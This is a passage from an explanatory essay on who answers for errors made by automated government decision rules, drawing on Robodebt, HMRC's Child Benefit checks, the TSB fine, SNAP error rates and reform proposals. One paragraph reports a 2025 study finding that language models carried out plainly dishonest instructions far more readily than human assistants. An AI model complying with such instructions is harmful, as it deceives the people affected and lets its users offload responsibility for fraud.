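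Kiener and another philosopher, David Enoch, go further and argue that people in a suitable position can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. One objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now replies that the responsibility already existed, because many people were answerable, and that the declaration permits others to hold one of them to account without choosing arbitrarily. If commanders had freely accepted the risk of punishment for what they could not control, the declaration would also weaken Sparrow's complaint that such punishment is unfair.

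This fits the bank-fault case well. The director can apologise, pay people promptly and accept that her own position may suffer, without pretending that she could have foreseen the fault. In the known-error case, the same gesture can mislead. If she announces that she "takes full responsibility", she may appear generous when she is only admitting to a decision she made, and the announcement may replace an inquiry into why she made it. A declaration also means little if nothing follows from it. The person who makes it should have had some say over the rule, because otherwise an organisation could persuade a junior employee to take the blame.

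So there may be nobody to blame for the first weekend of the bank fault, as with some accidents outside computing. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separate gaps in culpability from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. An agency can have a culpability gap without the other three. But the best-documented mass errors look more like the known-error case. An Australian policy official found the flaw in averaging within a week, and HMRC could have worked out the effect of moving the employment check from its own pilot.

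### Agency laundering

Officials can also use a system to make it look as though nobody decided. Rubel and colleagues call this *agency laundering*. It happens when officials who are responsible for some area give a system, person or process a part in causing what happens there, and present it as neutral, relevant or reliable. This hides the officials' own part, so they fail to account properly for the results.

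The system need not be a computer. In one of their examples, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears the reaction. He could do it alone, but he appoints a committee whose members he knows will vote to abolish it, then tells the subject's defenders that the committee decided. If he had appointed the committee because he believed in democratic government, he would not be laundering anything, even if he could predict the vote. He would only have to explain to his colleagues why he had set up the committee, and he could do so honestly.

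Rubel and colleagues' most relevant case is Houston's public schools, which decided which teachers to dismiss using EVAAS, a statistical system that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. Teachers could not check their scores in practice, because each score depended on all the others and recalculating them would have been very expensive. The district defended the system as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But pupils can make progress for many reasons, and the American Statistical Association had noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on test scores. Rubel and colleagues conclude that by telling teachers they were ineffective when the evidence did not show it, the district hid its own choice to dismiss people for something they may not have controlled.

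They do not think every use of a score is laundering. In the Wisconsin case, where a judge considered a commercial risk score in sentencing, they find no laundering because the judge gave independent reasons and the state's supreme court kept the responsibility with trial judges. Their reading is more generous than Green's, and they acknowledge that the judge may have been inventing reasons for a result the software had already suggested. If so, the court's safeguard would not have worked in practice.

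In the known-error case, the director would be laundering her agency if she told refused claimants that the system treats everyone objectively but left out that she had approved it knowing its error rate. She could also do this by appealing to a responsibility gap. Rubel and colleagues point out that a manufacturer who responds to an injury by saying that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to be responsible may be using that idea to avoid giving an account. They leave open whether real gaps exist and whether people can launder their agency unintentionally.

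### Could a responsibility gap be a good thing?

Mainz and colleagues argue that there is some reason to welcome responsibility gaps. They imagine a government that must choose between officials and an AI system to decide who gets financial help. The two are equally accurate and make the same kinds of mistakes. If officials decide, some of them will wrong people by refusing them money they are owed. This is bad for the officials, who may face punishment and guilt. Mainz and colleagues add that being a wrongdoer is bad in itself. If your daughter had been in a violent fight, you would hope that she had not started it, even if nobody could find out. If nobody is responsible for the AI system's decisions, the same number of people go without money they are owed, but fewer people become wrongdoers.

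The argument assumes that responsibility gaps exist, and it gives only one reason among many. The paper accepts that most real gaps may still be worth avoiding. It also considers the objection that automation takes away people's credit for good decisions. In one illustration, a right decision is worth +10 to the person who makes it and a wrong one −10. Officials who are right only four times in ten average −2 per decision, which is worse than the system's 0. But at the agency's 95 per cent accuracy, the average is +9, which favours the caseworkers. A wrong decision would have to count more than 19 times as much as a right one to reverse this.

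Mainz and colleagues think wrongs often weigh more, but their example is a recruiter who rejects someone out of racial prejudice. A caseworker who makes an honest mistake with a confusing file has done something much less serious, so automation spares the caseworker much less. And if the director is responsible for the errors she could foresee, the system has only moved the wrongdoing from up to 1,000 people to one.

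### Whom people blame in experiments

People's reactions may not follow any of these arguments, but they matter in practice because public anger often starts the inquiries that make organisations explain themselves. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies with more than 3,900 people in the United States, Canada and Norway, who read about gender discrimination in hiring by either a person or an algorithm. Participants were less outraged when the algorithm discriminated. They were also less likely to find the company legally liable, and gave it less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

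The researchers think algorithms provoke less outrage than people do because people do not think machines have prejudiced motives. In one study, participants were more outraged if male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm. Among more than 150 Norwegian technology workers, even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm than by a person.

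This explanation is uncertain. In four studies with 1,252 people, reported in the conference poster *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) found that people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that when an AI system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, people blamed its developer and user more, but not the system. Seeing a bad reason may therefore direct people's anger towards the humans involved.

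Most people in these studies judged what had happened to somebody else. *For Me or Against Me* (2024) examined reactions to decisions about the participants themselves. It found that people considered an unfavourable decision fairer, and reacted less negatively, when it came from AI than when it came from a human. If benefit claimants respond the same way, an agency that automates its decisions may receive fewer complaints even if it makes just as many mistakes. Low complaint numbers would then be an even less reliable sign of accuracy.

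Officials who keep the final decision do not seem to escape blame by following an algorithm. In a pre-registered American experiment, about 2,800 people read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. The researchers varied whether the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer, both or neither, and whether the judge followed it. On a 100-point scale, people blamed the judge about 9 points more for following the algorithm, and 6 points more for overruling it, than for deciding alone. Whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm made no significant difference. In a second experiment with 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

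This is compatible with the findings of Bigman and colleagues, who compared decisions made by an algorithm with decisions made by a person. Here, a judge was always in charge, and some participants thought that following the algorithm meant neglecting the judge's own duty to decide. Officials may expect more protection from blame than they would get. The economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made Kentucky judges about 50 per cent more likely to be lenient in borderline bail cases, and suggested that they expected some of the blame to fall on the algorithm if they were wrong.

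People also draw wider conclusions from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Chiara Longoni and colleagues tested this in 13 pre-registered studies with 3,724 participants, published in 2023. People who learned that one government algorithm had failed were more likely to expect another to fail than people who learned of an official's mistake were to expect one from another official. Participants saw algorithms as more alike than humans. Expecting another failure is sensible if two agencies use the same vendor's model, but unfair to an agency whose rule has nothing in common with the one that failed. It may also draw attention away from the people who approved the faulty rule.

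Delegating to a machine can change people's behaviour before any harm occurs. In 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people earned more money for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report them. When they could only set the machine a goal between accuracy and profit, 12 to 16 per cent were honest. Language models from 2023 and 2024 were also much more likely than human assistants to carry out plainly dishonest instructions.

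The goal setting let participants cheat without ever telling the machine to lie. An official who tells a vendor to maximise recovered debts similarly never has to ask for false accusations. The comparison has limits, since the participants were cheating to gain small sums for themselves, and a real official would have colleagues, lawyers and a career to think about.

These experiments vary who decides, who gives advice or how people delegate, so they provide little evidence on whether blame grows with the number of people harmed, which matters most for a shared rule. The drunk-driving story has one defendant and one victim. Research outside computing gives some reason to doubt that blame grows in proportion. In 2011, Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell found that people judged a fraud less severe, and recommended less punishment, when it had 30 victims than when it had three. Nobody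 appears to have tested whether people divide the blame differently when a single rule wrongly refuses 5,000 claimants than when 1,000 caseworkers each wrongly refuse five.

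## Which reforms make someone answer for the total?

Public blame may not grow with the number of people harmed, so an organisation that wants someone to answer for 5,000 wrong refusals has to arrange that in advance. It can name an owner for the rule, require approval before launch, try the rule on a few cases first, publish the rule's error rate, or correct all the affected cases at once. These reforms make different people answer for different things, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

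### A named owner who can stop the rule

Neither Robodebt nor HMRC's first Child Benefit rollout had a *rule owner*, one named person with the power to stop the rule and a duty to answer for its results. That doesn't prove an owner would have prevented the harm.

The closest real test is Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which since 2016 has required banks to tell regulators in writing which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If a bank breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can punish the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it, even without proof of dishonesty.

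In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its 5.2 million customers' accounts to a new computer system that did not work properly, and many customers could not reach their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the supplier was ready to run the system. Abarca had been careless rather than dishonest, and he had already left the job, either of which would probably have spared him a penalty in the Robodebt proceedings.

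There is little evidence beyond individual cases. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved people's behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that. Nobody seems to have compared how many customers banks harmed before and after the regime began.

The TSB case also illustrates the main objection, that a named owner may become a scapegoat. Abarca appears to be the only person regulators fined, although the bank's board had also overseen the move. The reasonable-steps test gives some protection, because an owner who asked for more testing and was refused can show that to a regulator, who can then question whoever refused. It helps little if the owner never had the power to stop the rule. A forum can check this by asking whether the owner has ever stopped or delayed anything.

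### Approval before launch and after changes

An independent lawyer or engineer who approves a rule answers for one version of it on one date. The best evidence for requiring such approval comes from Robodebt, where competent independent advice would probably have prevented the launch. But approval can fail, as it did when the board that approved HMRC's use of travel data had seen results from a procedure that HMRC was about to change.

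That board has since introduced an annual check in which organisations must declare any variations, according to the National Audit Office. HMRC's first rollout lasted only about three months, so an annual declaration could easily come too late. Approval has to come before a change takes effect, and somebody has to decide which changes are important enough to need approval.

The auditors recommend that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it cannot staff a scheme as planned, since a change in staffing can matter as much as a change to the code. A more general test would be to run the old and new versions of a scheme on the same past cases and require fresh approval if the new one harms more than a set number of people. In HMRC's pilot, for example, removing the employment check would have stopped payments to 527 more people, all of whom HMRC staff had cleared.

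Such a test also partly answers the objection that approval becomes paperwork. Robodebt's officials could tick a box to confirm that they had assessed the legal risk, but inventing a list of people whose results had changed would have been harder. Still, no document can guarantee that the approver reads the list.

### What Canada, the EU and Australia require

Canada has tried formal approval the longest. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, makes a senior official responsible for completing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system is used. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. Independent experts must review systems at the second level and above. The department's most senior official must approve those at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve those at the fourth.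 Departments must also consult their lawyers from the start of a project. The directive covers simple rules as well as AI, so it would have required an assessment for a system like Robodebt.

The department fills in the questionnaire itself, however, and gets a 15 per cent reduction in the score if it reports enough safeguards. A system with a raw score of 55 per cent belongs in the third level, but the reduction would move it to the second, where it would not need the senior official's approval. The reduction is reasonable if the safeguards work, but at this stage the department may only have promised them.

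Publication has also been incomplete. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, listed about 300 uses of AI and automation in the federal government, which had published fewer than 20 assessments. Some of the tools she listed made no decisions about people or predated the directive, so the gap overstates how many departments broke the rules. But the gap means outsiders cannot easily tell which systems should have had an assessment.

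The EU's AI Act will require public bodies, and some companies such as lenders, to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's rights before using it for the first time. They will have to identify who it will affect, what harm it could do them and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs. They must then send the results to a regulator, but they don't need its approval. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, so there is no evidence yet on whether the assessments change anything.

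Australia has done the least, although it had the clearest warning. The Royal Commission into Robodebt proposed a body "with the power to monitor and audit" automated decisions, iTnews reported, covering their fairness and ease of use as well as the technology. According to IDM, it also proposed a common legal framework under which people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms.

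The government accepted all the Commission's recommendations at least in principle but promised only to consider the framework and the new body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. In April, Chaney (2026) complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* that "nothing has changed". iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* has since reported that the government is moving towards regulation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has been investigating complaints about the aged-care program whose results assessors cannot override.

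| | Who answers | For what | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | A senior official in the department | Assessing the system before launch and monitoring it afterwards | In force, with few published assessments |
| EU | The deployer, to a regulator | Risks it can foresee before first use | Postponed |
| Australia | Departments, to a new auditing body | How the system works and whether it is fair | Proposed; no framework law yet, apparently |

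None of these regimes sets a number of wrong outcomes at which an organisation must stop using a decision rule. An Australian auditing body could have done the most about Robodebt, if it had been able to demand the legal advice that officials withheld from the Ombudsman.

### Starting with 50 cases a week

HMRC's second attempt to check Child Benefit against travel records, which began in March 2026, is a good example of a staged rollout. HMRC now gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends their payments, then another month before it decides. It checks for a current job at the start and uses ferry and Channel Tunnel records as well as flights. It leaves out parents whose absence ended before the child was born, and people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland.

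HMRC opened at most 50 new enquiries a week at first, and at most 100 from the second half of April. A separate team checked every case, and staff phoned claimants to find out whether they understood the letters. A group led by a director decides when to raise the volume.

A cap limits how many people a hidden fault can affect before anyone discovers it. That number is roughly the weekly volume multiplied by the weeks it takes to learn the results. If HMRC needs nine weeks to settle a case, a fault would affect about 450 people at 50 cases a week, and more than 47,000 at 5,240 a week, the peak of the first rollout.

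But a cap only gives an organisation time to notice a problem. The first rollout also began slowly, and HMRC then expanded it without having decided what result would make it stop. A *stopping threshold* is a result, fixed in advance, at which the organisation must halt. HMRC's pilot implied that about 46 per cent of the people it stopped paying would be eligible. Suppose HMRC had promised to open 200 enquiries, wait for the results, and stop if 105 or more of these people were eligible. It would have had about a 4 per cent chance of stopping unnecessarily if the true share had been 46 per cent, and about a 97 per cent chance of stopping at 59 per cent, the share in the actual rollout.

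Waiting for all 200 results is important. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, sent Parliament's Treasury Committee monthly figures for the first rollout in September. By the end of November 2025, 92 per cent of the people whose cases HMRC had closed were eligible, but the final share was about 61 per cent. Eligible people replied quickly, while HMRC took longer to decide against those who did not reply. A threshold based on the first cases to close would stop almost any scheme of this kind.

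Telephone calls would have given a faster warning. In the week of 29 September, HMRC handled calls equal to 13 per cent of its open enquiries, up from 4 per cent two weeks earlier. If it had stopped at the end of that week, about 14,200 of the 23,794 people would have kept their payments. This threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, but HMRC had expected more calls as it expanded and had not decided how many would be too many.

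### Did the second rollout work?

HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July 2026 and closed about 650 of them. Almost half of the closed cases concerned ineligible people, compared with 39 per cent in the first rollout. Marks presents this as evidence that the checks still find many ineligible claims.

The comparison makes the new process look better than it should. The first rollout's 39 per cent includes 5,327 people whom the employment check cleared after their payments had stopped, while the second rollout removes such people before opening an enquiry. Without them, the first figure is about 51 per cent, so HMRC's targeting has not clearly improved. The targeting may look better once the slower cases close, since more of those are likely to be ineligible.

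The bigger improvement is that eligible people who reply on time keep their money during the enquiry. Parliament cannot judge this improvement without knowing how many eligible people still lost payments, and the letter does not include that number. HMRC also changed so many things at once that nobody can tell how much the cap contributed.

If HMRC had kept to 50 and then 100 enquiries a week, it would have opened only about 1,800 by 27 July, so it must have gone well above 100 a week before it knew most of the 4,100 results. It has now moved the work from its closely supervised first phase into routine operation.

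HMRC is also considering using a longer period of travel history, the kind of change that went unnoticed in 2025. This time it plans to exclude people whose absence predates their claim and to avoid investigating anyone twice for the same absence. Marks writes that the change will stay within the existing data-sharing agreement, but the 2025 change did too. It would be more useful for someone outside the team to see test results before the change takes effect.

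Caps cost money. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million HMRC had forecast, though he does not say how much of the reduction comes from going slowly. HMRC's original, conservative estimate was that it lost between £10 million and £30 million a year to claimants who had left the country, so a six-month delay might cost £5 million to £15 million. HMRC can try to recover some overpayments later, but a backdated payment in November is much less help to a family that could not pay its rent in October.

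Limiting how many cases a rule decides is harder to defend when the rule gives people a benefit. If the agency's new rule would approve claimants whom caseworkers wrongly refuse, a cap of 50 claims a week would keep the rest of those claimants waiting. The agency could instead cap only refusals, letting the rule approve claims at full volume and sending most of its proposed refusals to caseworkers. This would take staff time and allow some overpayments, but it would prevent a new fault in the rule from causing thousands of refusals before anyone noticed.

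### Publishing the error rate

Publishing an error rate makes an organisation answer to the public for its total mistakes, but only for the kinds the rate counts. HMRC's headline figure for Child Benefit fraud and error, £270 million a year, measures overpayments, so wrongly stopping payments to thousands of eligible people does not add to it. The auditors recommend that HMRC monitor claimants' experience as well as the fraud it finds.

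The American food assistance programme SNAP has been doing this for much longer. States recheck random samples of cases, federal officials recheck some of those, and states with high error rates can owe the federal government money. The error rates include underpayments as well as overpayments, and a separate measure covers mistakes in refusing or ending benefits.

The reported national payment error rate fell to about 3 per cent by 2013, but federal auditors later found that states had biased their reviews to report fewer errors. The government published no national rate for 2015 or 2016, and several states paid settlements over the false figures. With better measurement, the rate for 2017 was above 6 per cent. Financial penalties had given states a reason to hide errors as well as to prevent them. A published rate is therefore much more useful if outsiders draw the sample and decide what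 counts as an error.

### Correcting everyone's case at once

Automatic correction makes an organisation pay for errors that affected people who never complained. In a second letter to the Treasury Committee in September, Marks (2026) described how HMRC would correct an old mistake in the State Pension figures it used to calculate some people's tax. HMRC first changed its systems to prevent new errors. It will then find the people affected since the 2020–21 tax year and repay them without waiting for a claim. It expects to return about £19.3 million to 3.2 million people, mostly by April 2027.

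That is about £6 each, so hardly anyone would have appealed or filled in a form. HMRC cannot reliably identify people who overpaid before 2020–21 from its data, so they will have to ask it to look at their case and provide the evidence themselves. How far an organisation can correct its mistakes depends on how long it keeps usable records.

The evidence for automatic correction is better than the evidence for the other reforms. American states restored Medicaid cover to hundreds of thousands of people after the household error, and Australia cancelled Robodebt's averaged debts for people who had never appealed. But the correction came late in Australia, and it didn't make an official explain the mistake in either country. HMRC has left that explanation to an internal audit.

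It is hard to decide what should trigger the correction. HMRC found the pension error itself and could admit it without much harm to itself. An agency that has been quietly conceding appeals has a reason to deny that the cases have anything in common. Parliament could remove that choice by requiring a group correction whenever a tribunal finds a fault in the rule. The agency might then fight each appeal much harder, as the South African government has done over its relief grant. The law would therefore also need to protect claimants from the cost and delay.

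### A personal duty to tell the truth

Britain may soon make officials personally liable for some of what they say after a failure. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill is widely called the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people died and officials later blamed the victims. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) explain that officials would have to tell an inquiry if they had relevant information, without being asked, and then give the help it requested. Failing to do so could be a crime. Officials would also commit an offence if they misled the public intentionally or recklessly and knew, or should have known, that their conduct was seriously improper.

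The duty would cover inquiries that ministers set up and coroners' investigations into deaths. It would not automatically cover ombudsmen, who are more likely to investigate a faulty benefits rule. In *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026), the legal charity Public Law Project asked MPs to add them. The Labour MP Vaz said in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)* that the government plans to extend the duty to "key ombudsman investigations". With that extension, a British official who withheld legal advice from an ombudsman, as Serena Wilson did in Australia, could face prosecution.

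This would deal with one of the main reasons Robodebt lasted so long, but it would not make anyone answer for the total. An official could carelessly approve a bad rule, tell an inquiry everything and still comply with the duty. The Bill would also replace the offence of misconduct in public office with two new ones. One concerns a failure to prevent death or serious injury, so it would not cover cases where people only lost money. The other concerns seriously improper acts, which would probably not include an honest mistake in a formula.

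MPs backed the Bill in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026). UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page showed it still in the House of Lords on 26 November. ExecProsec's petition to bring MPs and peers under the same duties, *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, gives 7 December as the date of a vote on that change.
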